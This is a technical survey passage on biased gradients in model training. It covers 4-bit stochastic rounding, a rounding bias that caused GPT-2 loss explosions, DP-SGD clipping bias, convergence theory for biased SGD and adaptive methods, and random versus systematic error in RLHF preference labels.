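Most of the work in training a language model is matrix multiplication, which is faster with numbers stored in fewer bits. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that its Blackwell chips run four to six times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on BF16, the usual 16-bit format. NVFP4, the 4-bit format in the title, rounds each number to 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6, after a scale factor shared by each block of 16 numbers fits the block into this range. Developers training at 8 bits have mostly managed with finer scale factors and other stability fixes, but stochastic rounding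 of gradients has become common at 4 bits.

The effect of stochastic rounding depends on where it is applied. During the backward pass, a layer multiplies the gradient from the layer above by its stored inputs and by its weights. Both products are linear in that gradient, so if the rounded gradient has the right mean, the products do too. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies stochastic rounding only to this gradient and rounds everything else to the nearest value.

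Rounding errors with a mean of zero may not average out in the forward pass, because it contains nonlinear functions. Suppose a score difference of 2 rounds to 0 or 4 with equal probability. The mean is still 2, but the average predicted probability is (0.5 + 0.982)/2 = 0.741 instead of σ(2) = 0.881. NVIDIA's engineers found stochastic rounding harmful in the forward pass, which they attribute to its larger error on each value.

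Their main experiment trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, and compared it with an 8-bit run. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of training and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%, but the 4-bit model was about three points worse at coding. Convergence got worse when they turned off stochastic rounding partway through training, and also when they removed any of the recipe's other main components, such as the use of 16 bits for some layers. Unbiased rounding was therefore necessary for this result but not sufficient.

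Later runs have been longer, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports stable NVFP4 training on 25 trillion tokens. In a smaller comparison, it also found about three times as many zero weight gradients as in 16-bit training, because very small values had rounded to zero. That count alone can't establish a bias, since stochastic rounding also rounds most very small values to zero but occasionally rounds one up, which preserves the average.

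*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) measured the effect of 4-bit training on loss by switching to 16 bits at three points in the run and continuing for 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit loss was higher by 0.33%, 0.34% and 0.03%. The whole run speeds up less than the multiplications do. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a report on a smaller model, puts the overall speedup from NVFP4 at about 20%.

Stochastic rounding gives the correct mean but adds variance. *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026) describes an unbiased method with less error. On normally distributed numbers in NVFP4, the researchers measured a mean squared error of 0.0090 for rounding to the nearest, 0.0235 for stochastic rounding and 0.0094 for their method. The method applies a random rotation to a block of numbers, rounds the result to the nearest values, and multiplies by a correction factor to make up for the length lost in rounding.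 This factor lies between about 0.94 and 1.06, too fine an adjustment for an 8-bit scale factor to store, so the method rounds the scale factor stochastically. Panferov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, much smaller than NVIDIA's.

Some biases do no visible harm. Some recent formats try two ways of representing each block and keep the one with the smaller error, which makes stochastic rounding biased. In the 0.3 example, if a chip rounded 0.3 twice at random and kept the closer result, it would store 1 only when both attempts gave 1, and the mean would be 0.09. *Adaptive Block-Scaled Data Types* (2026) confirms that such formats are biased on real gradients, mostly for a few very large values. In its experiments, choosing the format by a separate calculation before the random rounding did not improve the training loss.

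### A training failure caused by rounding

For more than two years, users reported that GPT-2 models could train normally for several thousand steps before the loss suddenly exploded. This happened in BF16 training with flash attention, a memory-saving way to compute attention layers. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, replayed one such run with identical data and traced the failure to a bias in rounding to the nearest value.

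An attention layer adds up vectors from many tokens, each multiplied by a weight. Before normalisation the largest weight is exactly 1, so two tokens that tie for the highest score both have a weight of 1. Multiplying by 1 leaves their BF16 values unchanged, and the layer adds those values together. BF16 stores 8 significant bits, but the sum of two such numbers may need 9. When the ninth bit is 1, the sum lies exactly halfway between two storable numbers.

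The standard rounding rule sends half of these ties up and half down. Here, tiny contributions from other tokens had already pushed the sum just past the halfway point, so it always rounded away from zero. The affected features had mostly negative values, so the output was too negative. In one case the layer stored −4.71875 instead of −4.70399.

An error of 0.3% would be harmless if its sign varied. But the backward pass multiplies the output by the incoming gradient, which was also negative in the same features, so the resulting error was consistently positive. That error then multiplied a matrix that was similar across tokens and training steps. As a result, the errors accumulated in one direction of the weights until the weights grew abnormally large and the loss exploded.

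Qiu and Yao tested this explanation by changing one step at a time. Training stayed stable when they computed only the affected sum in 32 bits. It also stayed stable when they slightly changed the formula to keep every weight below 1 when scores tie, a change that would make no difference in exact arithmetic. With that change, a small GPT-2 model trained for 600,000 steps without the explosion. Their evidence comes from one kind of failure in GPT-2 models, so it may not explain other instabilities. It does show that ordinary rounding, whose errors roughly average out on random data, can be biased on the data that a particular network produces.

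### Clipping and noise for privacy

An algorithm is differentially private if changing one example in the dataset can alter the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. *Private Adaptive Gradient Methods for Convex Optimization* (Asi, Duchi and colleagues, 2021) describes SGD with added noise as the standard way to achieve differential privacy. The best-known version, DP-SGD (Abadi and co-authors, 2016), computes the gradient of each example separately, clips any gradient longer than a threshold C to length C, averages the results and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to C.

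Clipping is necessary because a fixed amount of noise can hide one example's influence only if that influence is limited. The noise itself has a mean of zero and averages out, as the theory predicts. For convex losses with bounded gradients, Asi and colleagues give the resulting excess loss as order √d/(nε) for n examples and d parameters, which is the best possible in the worst case. Doubling the number of examples therefore halves this excess loss.

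The clipping is biased. Take four examples with gradients of +4, −1, −1 and −1. Their mean is +0.25. Clipping at 1 turns the first into +1 and leaves the others alone, and the mean becomes −0.5. Clipping at 2 gives −0.25, and clipping at 3 gives zero. Only a threshold above 3 preserves the sign, and only one of at least 4 preserves the mean. (Many ordinary training recipes also clip gradients, but they clip the minibatch average. At a threshold of 1, that would leave the average of +0.25 untouched.)

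SGD with clipping still converges in simple cases, though to a different point. Suppose the four gradients above come from squared losses ½(θ − c)² at θ = 0, with c equal to −4, 1, 1 and 1. The average loss has its minimum at the mean of the c values, −0.25. With clipping at 1, the average gradient is zero at θ = 0.667, where the clipped gradient of +1 balances three gradients of −0.333. This point minimises the average Huber loss, which grows more slowly than the squared loss for distant observations. The clipped gradients are biased estimates of the squared loss's gradient but unbiased estimates of the Huber loss's gradient.

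The harm from clipping depends on the shape of the gradient noise. If the noise is symmetric around the true gradient, then in one dimension the clipped gradient cannot have the wrong sign on average, because each deviation on one side has an equally likely counterpart on the other. Chen, Wu and Hong developed this argument for many dimensions in 2020 and bounded the harm by how far the gradients are from a symmetric distribution. They also proposed adding symmetric noise before clipping, which reduces the bias but increases the variance.

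In 2023, Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich proved that without the assumption of symmetry, clipped SGD can stall at a gradient norm of order s²/C, or s if that is smaller, however small the step size. Here s² is the noise variance and C is the clipping threshold. When the true gradient is shorter than C/2, clipping can act only if the noise is longer than C/2, and noise that large contributes at most 2s²/C to the average noise length. Doubling the threshold therefore halves this bound on the bias but doubles the standard deviation of the privacy noise. Asi and colleagues balance the two by raising the threshold as the dataset grows, since more data makes the privacy noise less important.

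The algorithm knows exactly what it clipped off and could correct for it with error feedback, but this residual comes from private data and would influence later steps without the protection of the clipping limit. *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2020) raises this concern about a private form of sign compression, and its method keeps the residual on the central server instead of on the machines that hold the data.

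In the linear reward model, a developer can avoid clipping bias entirely by setting the threshold C to at least the length of the longest φ, because no gradient (σ(θ·φ) − y)φ is longer than φ. For example, if every answer's feature vector has length at most 1, then φ has length at most 2, and C = 2 adds no bias. DP-SGD then has the same limit point as ordinary SGD on the same labels.

A lower threshold needs less noise but distorts the raters' preferences. Suppose every pair has φ = (1, −1), with length 1.41, and raters choose the accurate answer 80% of the time. Ordinary SGD tends towards a predicted probability of 0.8. With C = 0.5, clipping limits the size of the bracket to 0.354. At a prediction of 0.8, a vote for the accurate answer has a bracket of −0.2, which clipping doesn't change. A vote for the agreeable answer has a bracket of 0.8, which clipping reduces to 0.354. The average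 gradient is zero only when the predicted probability p satisfies 0.8(1 − p) = 0.2 × 0.354, which gives p = 0.91.

Clipping therefore reduces the influence of votes to which the model assigns low probability, which come mostly from the minority. If 60% of the votes favoured the agreeable answer because of rater bias, the same threshold would raise the predicted probability of that choice to 0.76.

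*Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Inan and colleagues, 2023) also applies DP-SGD to a neural reward model, which it trains between private fine-tuning and private reinforcement learning. A neural network's gradients have no limit as simple as the length of φ, so a developer normally cannot choose a threshold in advance that is certain never to clip them. The developer can instead randomise the labels before training, which also biases the gradient, but by a known amount that the developer can correct.

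## A general theory of biased gradients, 2000 to 2026

Top-k selection, clipping and sign compression all bias the gradient, and researchers at first wrote a separate convergence proof for each method. A general theory describes the bias by its size alone, whatever its source. By 2020, researchers could use this theory to distinguish bias that only slows SGD from bias that changes where SGD ends up, and to quantify the remaining error.

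### Errors that die out

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *Gradient Convergence in Gradient Methods with Errors*, studied the update θ ← θ + α_n(s_n + w_n), where s_n is a descent direction of a smooth loss F and w_n is a random or deterministic error. With step sizes α_n that shrink to zero and standard conditions on s_n and w_n, they proved that the loss either falls without limit or converges to a finite value with the gradient tending to zero. Unlike earlier proofs, theirs did not assume that the loss has a lower bound or that the gradients stay bounded.

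The conditions on w_n in this result have to exclude errors with a constant non-zero average. With such an error, the iterates could settle only where the gradient cancels that average, and so is not zero.

Chen and Luss studied errors that a developer can shrink by drawing larger samples. Their example was a neural network that makes predictions about the nodes of a graph. The prediction for one node depends on its neighbours, their neighbours and so on, so computing the exact gradient for a single example may require the whole graph. Sampling a fixed number of nodes in each layer needs less computation. This biases the gradient, because the sampled averages pass through nonlinear functions, but the estimate is consistent, meaning that the probability of an error above any fixed size falls to zero as the sample grows.

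A consistent estimate can be biased at every sample size. If we estimate a variance by dividing the sum of the squared deviations from the sample mean by N, the estimate is too low on average by a fraction 1/N, which is 10% for ten observations and 0.1% for a thousand. The bias need not shrink as N grows. Chen and Luss give the example of an estimate of zero that equals N with probability 1/N and is otherwise 0. It is consistent, but its average is 1 for every N.

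They assumed that the probability of a relative error above δ falls exponentially with the sample size. Given large enough samples, SGD then converges at the same rates as with unbiased gradients, with high probability instead of on average. However, these rates are in terms of the number of steps, T, not the number of samples. Their theorem gets the 1/T rate for strongly convex losses by letting δ shrink in proportion to 1/T. For an ordinary sample average, the exponent is roughly proportional to δ², so each step would need a sample of order T² log T.

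Rater bias is different, because larger samples do not shrink it.

### A bound on the bias

Ajalloeian and Stich allowed the bias to persist. They wrote the gradient estimate as

g = ∇F(θ) + b(θ) + ξ,

where b(θ) is the gradient bias and ξ is noise with a mean of zero, and they assumed that

‖b(θ)‖² ≤ m‖∇F(θ)‖² + ζ², with 0 ≤ m < 1.

The constant m limits the relative bias, which shrinks with the gradient, and ζ² limits the additive bias, which can be present even where the gradient is zero.

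Additive bias arises, for example, when a developer can compute the loss F but not its gradient, and so estimates the gradient from two values of the loss, as (F(θ + τ) − F(θ))/τ. For F(θ) = 0.1θ², this estimate is 0.2θ + 0.1τ. The true gradient is 0.2θ, so the bias is 0.1τ everywhere, including at the minimum. In many dimensions, researchers use a random version of this method, and Ajalloeian and Stich show that it too has m = 0 and a ζ² proportional to τ².

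### The descent lemma with bias

The derivation starts, as in the unbiased case, from the smoothness of F. Take one step, θ′ = θ − αg, and average over the noise. The average of ‖g‖² is the squared length of the mean gradient estimate plus the noise variance, which is at most s², so

E[F(θ′)] ≤ F(θ) − α∇F·(∇F + b) + (βα²/2)(‖∇F + b‖² + s²).

If α is at most 1/β, then βα² is at most α, and we can replace the factor in front of ‖∇F + b‖² with α/2. Now multiply everything out. The product ∇F·b appears once with a factor of −α and once with a factor of +α, so it cancels, which leaves

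E[F(θ′)] ≤ F(θ) − (α/2)‖∇F‖² + (α/2)‖b‖² + βα²s²/2.

Inserting the bound on the bias gives the modified descent lemma:

E[F(θ′)] ≤ F(θ) − (α/2)(1 − m)‖∇F‖² + (α/2)ζ² + βα²s²/2.

Relative bias multiplies the useful term by 1 − m, which is still positive. The noise term is proportional to α², so it becomes negligible when the steps are small enough. But the additive bias term and the useful term are both proportional to α, so halving the step size halves both. Once (1 − m)‖∇F‖² falls below ζ², the lemma no longer guarantees progress at any step size.

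Ajalloeian and Stich also let the noise variance grow with the length of the average step. That requires smaller steps but does not change the form of the lemma.

### The floor under the gradient

Adding up the lemma over T steps, with D again standing for the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, gives

average of E‖∇F‖² ≤ (2D/(Tα) + αβs² + ζ²)/(1 − m).

With a step size proportional to 1/√T, the first two terms in the bracket approach zero as T grows, leaving the error floor ζ²/(1 − m).

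If the bias is purely relative, there is no floor, and SGD only takes longer. The number of steps grows by a factor of 1/(1 − m) without noise and 1/(1 − m)² when noise dominates. For m = 0.75, these factors are 4 and 16.

The difference comes from the rest points of the 1977 differential equation, where the average step is zero. With bias b, these are the points where ∇F = −b, so ‖∇F‖² = ‖b‖², which is at most m‖∇F‖² + ζ². If ζ² = 0, then ‖∇F‖² ≤ m‖∇F‖² with m < 1, so the gradient must be zero and every rest point is a critical point of F. If ζ² > 0, the inequality allows ‖∇F‖² to be as large as ζ²/(1 − m).

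Ajalloeian and Stich show that no general bound can be lower than this floor, using an example in which the bias is as large as the assumptions allow at every point. They take a fixed vector of length ζ and stretch it so that its squared length is exactly m‖∇F‖² + ζ². The inequality above then becomes an equality at any rest point, and the squared gradient norm is exactly ζ²/(1 − m). The example also shows that relative bias, harmless alone, increases the effect of additive bias. With ζ = 0.1, the gradient at the rest point has length 0.1 if m = 0 and length 0.2 if m = 0.75.

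### From small gradients to low loss

A small gradient does not by itself mean a low loss. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition supplies the link by requiring that

‖∇F(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ(F(θ) − F_min) for every θ,

where F_min is the lowest value of the loss and μ is a positive constant. In words, the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. Every critical point is then a global minimum, so the condition rules out saddles and poor local minima.

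This condition is weaker than strong convexity. For example, the loss ½(θ₁ − θ₂)² is flat along the line where the two weights are equal, so it is not strongly convex and has infinitely many minimisers. But its squared gradient norm is four times the loss, so it satisfies the condition with μ = 2.

Let e_k be the expected gap F(θ) − F_min before step k. Putting the condition into the modified descent lemma gives

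e_{k+1} ≤ (1 − αμ(1 − m))e_k + αζ²/2 + βα²s²/2.

The factor in front of e_k shrinks the initial gap geometrically, and the other two terms keep adding to it. In the long run the gap is at most

(ζ² + αβs²)/(2μ(1 − m)).

A smaller step size removes the part due to noise and leaves a floor of ζ²/(2μ(1 − m)).

### A quadratic with a constant bias

For the earlier loss F(θ) = 0.1θ² and the slope estimate with τ = 1, the average gradient estimate is 0.2θ + 0.1. It is zero at θ = −0.5, so the bias moves the limit point 0.5 away from the true minimum at 0. This distance is the size of the bias divided by the curvature, 0.1/0.2. The excess loss at the limit point is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The formula for the floor gives the same value, 0.01/0.4 = 0.025, with ζ² = 0.01, m = 0 and μ = 0.2.

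The estimate 0.2θ + 0.1 is the exact gradient of a different loss, 0.1θ² + 0.1θ, so SGD converges normally to the minimum of that loss.

A flatter loss makes the same bias more harmful:

| Curvature | Shift caused by a bias of 0.1 | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.25 |

For a quadratic loss in many dimensions, μ is the curvature in the flattest direction. The floor formula therefore applies to a bias that points in that direction. A bias of the same length in a steeper direction produces a lower floor.

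The floor applies to the end of the run, and an iterate may come closer to the minimum earlier. Starting from θ = 2 with α = 1 and no noise, the iterate is at 0.024 after 7 steps, with an excess loss of 0.00006. After 30 steps it is at −0.497, with an excess loss of 0.0247. Stopping after 7 steps would have been far better, but choosing that step would require knowing where the true minimum was.

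Noise can also hide a bias. If the noise variance is 1, the noise term in the long-run bound is 0.5α. That is 0.25 at α = 0.5, ten times the bias term, and 0.0025 at α = 0.005, a tenth of it. A developer who keeps cutting the step size would see the loss improve for a while and then level off. Ajalloeian and Stich found noise hiding a bias in a ten-dimensional least-squares problem, where they added a constant of 0, 0.001 or 0.1 to the gradient and kept the step size at 0.01. The bias of 0.001 mattered only in runs without noise.

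### When the iterates run away

Without the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, additive bias can make SGD diverge even on a convex loss. Ajalloeian and Stich use the Huber loss, which is ½x² + ½ for x between −1 and 1 and |x| elsewhere. Its slope is always between −1 and 1. If the bias is −2, the average gradient estimate is at most 1 − 2 = −1, so each step raises x by at least the step size α on average. Both x and the loss eventually grow without limit.

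This is consistent with the floor under the gradient. With ζ² = 4 and m = 0, the theorem guarantees only that the squared gradient ends up no larger than 4. The squared gradient of the Huber loss never exceeds 1, so every point on the line satisfies this bound and the theorem rules out none of them.

SGD still has a limit point when the bias is smaller. With a bias of −0.5, for example, it settles at x = 0.5. It diverges only if the bias is larger than any opposing gradient the loss can produce.

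The linear reward model also has a loss with nearly straight tails. Take a single pair in which one weight equals the score difference and error-free raters would split evenly. Near the minimum, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality holds with μ = 0.25. At a score difference of 10 it holds only with μ = 0.029 or less, and at 100 only with 0.0025 or less, so no positive μ works everywhere. A constant bias of −0.4 moves the limit point to 2.2, compared with 1.6 if the curvature stayed at 0.25. A bias of −0.6 would push the weight up forever, because the gradient never exceeds 0.5. (Biased labels can produce a bias of at most 0.5 here, and only if the actual raters are unanimous.)

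In *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation*, Surendran, Fermanian and colleagues (2024) list logistic regression and the Huber loss among the losses that satisfy the condition when the curvature at the minimum is positive. The claim holds in a bounded region around the minimum but not over the whole parameter space. To get the guarantee, a developer can confine the weights to such a region or, as Surendran and colleagues suggest, add a quadratic penalty.

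### A weaker assumption, Biased ABC

By 2023 the literature contained at least eight different assumptions about biased gradients. Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues (2023), in *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD*, worked out which of them imply which others and proposed a ninth, called Biased ABC, that all eight imply. It has two parts:

∇F·E[g] ≥ κ‖∇F‖² − c, and
E‖g‖² ≤ 2A(F − F_min) + B‖∇F‖² + C,

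where all five constants are non-negative and the useful case is κ > 0. The first inequality requires the average step to point downhill, apart from an allowance of c. The second limits the size of the steps. Limiting size alone would not be enough, since an estimator that always returned −∇F would pass that test and send SGD uphill.

This assumption limits the direction of the average step instead of the length of the bias. If a programming error makes every gradient three times too long, the bias is 2∇F, so m would have to be 4 and the 2020 theorem does not apply. SGD still converges as usual if the step size is a third as large, and Biased ABC covers this case with κ = 3 and c = 0. Demidovich and colleagues also wanted to cover uneven sampling, in which some training examples are more likely than others to enter a minibatch and the developer does not know by how much.

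The squared gradient has a floor of c/κ, and under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition the excess loss has a floor of c/(μκ). The 2020 assumption corresponds to κ = (1 − m)/2 and c = ζ²/2. The floor for the squared gradient is then ζ²/(1 − m), as before, but the floor for the excess loss is ζ²/(μ(1 − m)), twice the earlier value. In the quadratic example this gives 0.05, although the true excess loss is 0.025. The more general assumption also weakens the rate for a relative bias without noise, where the bound on the number of steps grows with 1/(1 − m)² instead of 1/(1 − m).

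A bound can contain a leftover term even when there is no error floor. For strongly convex losses, Demidovich and colleagues also bound the distance to the minimiser, and that bound contains a term proportional to C + 2c that no step size removes. But C is positive even for ordinary unbiased SGD with noise, where a smaller step size is known to remove the error, so in that case the leftover term comes from the method of proof.

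### Adagrad and RMSProp

The results so far apply to plain SGD. Adagrad and RMSProp, two simpler relatives of AdamW, adapt the step size by dividing each component of the gradient by the square root of an average of its past squared values. Adagrad averages over the whole run, while RMSProp gives more weight to recent gradients.

Surendran and colleagues proved that both methods approach critical points of a smooth non-convex loss at a rate of log n/√n + b_n after n steps, where b_n depends on the gradient bias. The b_n term can vanish if the bias shrinks over time, but not if the bias is constant.

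They illustrated this on a ten-dimensional least-squares problem, using Adagrad with step sizes proportional to 1/√n. With a constant bias, the error persisted. A bias that shrank as n^(−1/4) caused no lasting error, and shrinking it faster did not help significantly because the step sizes then limited convergence. In many simulation-based methods, the bias is inversely proportional to the number of samples per step, so a developer can achieve this decrease by drawing n^(1/4) samples at step n.

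Adaptive steps cannot remove a constant bias, because dividing a non-zero vector's components by positive numbers never makes the vector zero. In the algorithms that Surendran and colleagues analysed, the divisors depend only on earlier gradients, so the average step is the average gradient estimate with its components rescaled. As in SGD, this step is zero exactly where ∇F + b is zero. Adam's divisor also includes the current gradient, which can add a further bias of the kind that affects sign compression, and AdamW's weight decay also moves the limit point. The theorem therefore does not cover AdamW exactly, but it gives no reason to expect AdamW to correct a biased gradient.

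### What happens in an individual run

Ajalloeian and Stich's bounds concern averages over many possible runs. Paul, Shenoy and Mahindrakar (2026), in *Stochastic Recursive Inclusions under Biased Perturbations*, studied a single run with shrinking steps and a bias that never vanishes. They used input-to-state stability, a concept from control theory. A system has this property if a bounded disturbance can keep it only a bounded distance from its equilibrium, and that distance tends to zero as the disturbance does.

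The quadratic example has this property. Its differential equation with a disturbance u(t) is dθ/dt = −0.2θ + u(t). If u never exceeds 0.1 in size, then

|θ(t)| ≤ |θ(0)|e^(−0.2t) + 0.5.

The influence of the starting point fades, and the state ends up within 0.5 of the minimum even if the disturbance changes direction over time. This does not hold for the Huber loss, where a constant disturbance of 2 drives the state away from the minimum forever.

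Paul and colleagues proved that if the differential equation is input-to-state stable and the iterates stay bounded, SGD follows the equation closely enough to share its stability. For any distance from the equilibrium, there is a level of bias below which SGD's iterates eventually stay within that distance, with probability 1. They also gave conditions that keep the iterates bounded, and showed that losses satisfying the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition fit the theory under standard assumptions.

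Their theorem allows the bias to vary arbitrarily within its bound, as it might if some machines in a network were set up to send false gradients, so the iterates may wander within the neighbourhood without settling. If the bias depends only on θ, as in the quadratic example, the iterates can converge to a single point in the neighbourhood.

### Whether the floor exists, and how long it takes to reach

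No algorithm can guarantee a result below the floor, however many gradients it queries. Suppose a query at any θ returns 0.2θ + 0.1. The true gradient could be 0.2θ, with a bias of +0.1 and a minimum at 0, or 0.2θ + 0.2, with a bias of −0.1 and a minimum at −1. Both biases are within the same limit, and both cases give identical answers to every query, so the algorithm cannot distinguish them. Any point it returns is at least 0.5 from one of the two minima, which means an excess loss of at least 0.025 in that case. The worst-case excess loss is smallest at −0.5, the limit point of SGD.

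The number of queries needed to reach the floor is a separate matter. Suppose the target is a squared gradient of order ε + ζ², where ε is an allowance above the floor, and the bias is purely additive. Ajalloeian and Stich showed that SGD needs a number of steps of order

βD/(ε + ζ²) + βDs²/(ε² + ζ⁴).

This number grows without limit as ε shrinks if there is no bias, but levels off if there is, because making ε much smaller than ζ² gains nothing. A bias ten times smaller lowers the floor on the squared gradient by a factor of 100, but when noise dominates, SGD may need 10,000 times as many steps to reach that floor.

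Shyam and Bullins (2026), in *On the Limits of Biased Derivative Information for Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*, proved a lower bound of the same order. It applies to algorithms that change a coordinate only after a query has returned a non-zero value for it, as SGD does when it starts from zero. When ε is small and the bias is bounded, no such algorithm can reduce the worst-case number of queries needed to reach the target by more than a constant factor.

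The proof adapts the chain of hidden coordinates that Arjevani and colleagues used for unbiased gradients, with ε + ζ² as the target for the squared gradient. The bias affects only the coordinates already found and the next one, so it contains no information about the rest of the chain.

This lower bound applies to the number of queries needed to reach a target at or above the floor. It does not prove that the floor exists, because it does not by itself rule out an algorithm that gets below the floor with more queries. Ajalloeian and Stich's tightness example shows that the floor exists for SGD, and the two indistinguishable losses show that it exists for algorithms in general.

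Shyam and Bullins also considered algorithms that can query second and higher derivatives, any of which may be biased. The target is a gradient norm of order ε + ζ, where ζ now bounds the bias in every derivative. If the bias is at most of order ε, about ε⁻³ queries are both necessary and sufficient. For a bias of constant size, one of their methods needs about ε⁻² queries, compared with ε⁻³ for a simpler one. The extra derivatives can therefore save time, but they do not lower the target, which still contains ζ. If the bias is larger than every gradient of the loss, the starting point already meets the target.

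## From random to systematic rater error: what preference data show

The theory of biased gradients takes the size of the bias as given. In a reward model, the bias comes from the people who choose between answers, so only data about their choices can show its size and direction. Work on RLHF has commonly assumed that every pair of answers has a fixed probability of preference and that disagreement among raters is random noise around it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe and then question this assumption in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. If it holds, enough labels recover the preference. Studies since 2022 have found systematic errors as well as random ones, although the systematic errors are smaller and less uniform than one might expect.

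### What random flips do to the scores

Suppose that a rater records the wrong choice with probability ε, whatever the two answers contain. The first answer can then win a label in two ways. Either an error-free rater would have chosen it and no flip occurred, or an error-free rater would have rejected it and a flip did occur. If error-free choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of Δ, the probability of the recorded choice is

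P̃ = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ).

A reward model flexible enough to reproduce P̃ learns a score difference of log(P̃/(1 − P̃)). With ε = 0.1, a true score difference of 2 gives a choice probability of 0.805 instead of 0.881, so the model learns a difference of 1.42.

| True gap | Learned gap at ε = 0.1 | Learned gap at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
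| 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 2.19 | 0.85 |

When a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random, small reward gaps shrink to about 1 − 2ε times their true size. Large gaps are capped at log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 at ε = 0.1, because even a far worse answer wins a tenth of the labels.

These flips bias the gradient relative to that of the intended loss. They lower the choice probability of a preferred answer by ε(2P* − 1), moving it towards 0.5, and a developer who knows ε can correct the loss for this shift. Even without a correction, flips cannot change which answer in a pair is more likely to be chosen as long as ε is below 0.5. In the earlier example, error-free raters would choose the accurate answer 80% of the time, but the actual raters chose it 50% of the time. A flip rate of 0.1 would lower 80% only to 74%. Lowering it to 50% would take a flip rate of 0.5, which would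 make both answers equally likely to be chosen in every pair. The example must therefore involve something other than random flips.

Flips also make labels less informative. If two answers are nearly equal, a flip rate of ε multiplies the majority's margin over 50% by 1 − 2ε, and the number of labels needed to detect the margin is inversely proportional to its square. A flip rate of 0.1 therefore requires about 1.6 times as many labels, and a flip rate of 0.3 requires about 6 times as many.

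When a prompt has more than two answers, the labels can imply score gaps that no set of scores can match. For example, if three answers have true scores of 4, 2 and 0, then at ε = 0.1 the labels imply a gap of 1.42 between neighbours and 2.05 between the best and the worst. But in any set of scores, the outer gap must equal the sum of the inner ones, which is 2.83 here. A reward model of any size is therefore misspecified in this case. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit keeps the answers in order and spaces them about 1.2 apart.

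Uneven comparisons can reverse the order of two answers. Suppose answers A, B, C and D have true scores of 4.2, 4, 2 and 0. A is compared only with D, B is compared only with C, and C is also compared with D. A's learned score is then 2.07 above D's, while B's is 2.83 above D's, so B ranks above A despite being slightly worse. This cannot happen when each prompt has a single pair of answers and the network can fit every pair separately.

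### Experiments with random errors

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added random errors to the labels of HelpSteer2, a public dataset of about 8,700 training comparisons in which raters marked their preference on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. They replaced a share of the labels with levels drawn at random, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the result, and tested it on two benchmarks that check whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

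The flip rate is lower than the share of labels redrawn. Redrawing a quarter of the labels reverses only about 11% of those that favoured one answer, because three of the seven levels agree with the original direction, three oppose it and one is a tie.

| Labels redrawn | Preferences reversed | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
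| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

With three quarters of the labels redrawn, the reward model still ranked 72% of the RewardBench pairs correctly. The decline in accuracy before that point probably results from limited data. Redrawing a share c of the labels shrinks every majority's margin by a factor of 1 − c, so for close pairs, 8,700 labels with c = 0.75 provide about as much information as 540 clean ones.

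Accuracy hardly changed in the same paper's second condition, called "systematic shift". RewardBench scores stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% even when the shift affected every label. However, the formula moves each label one level up or down with equal probability, so the shift has no direction. It also cannot reverse a preference, because a label of +1 can fall only as far as a tie. The condition tests carelessness about the strength of a preference. The experiment has no condition in which raters consistently favour one kind of answer, so it is not evidence that reward models withstand biased raters.

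Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested random errors on a much larger dataset. They treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true scores, used them to label 300,000 pairs of answers to prompts from Arena, and trained smaller reward models on the labels. In one version, the answer with the higher true score always won. In the other, they drew each winner at random using the Bradley–Terry probability, and 33.6% of the labels differed from those in the first version.

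Aouad and colleagues measured quality by having each small reward model pick the best of up to 8,192 answers and looking up the true score of its choice. As the number of comparisons M grew from 600 to 300,000, the best true score rose roughly in line with √(log M) with both clean and noisy labels. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation with clean labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. More labels kept helping even when a third of them were "wrong", and they suggest that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

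These alterations differ from flips at a constant rate because they often reverse the labels of close pairs and rarely those of lopsided ones. This is exactly the pattern of disagreement that the Bradley–Terry loss assumes, so its minimum lies at the true score gaps, without compression. With the clean labels, which never contradict the true scores, the loss has no finite minimum. A high share of altered labels can therefore be harmless, and the share alone is a poor predictor of where training converges.

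*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates label noise in five public datasets using Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP.

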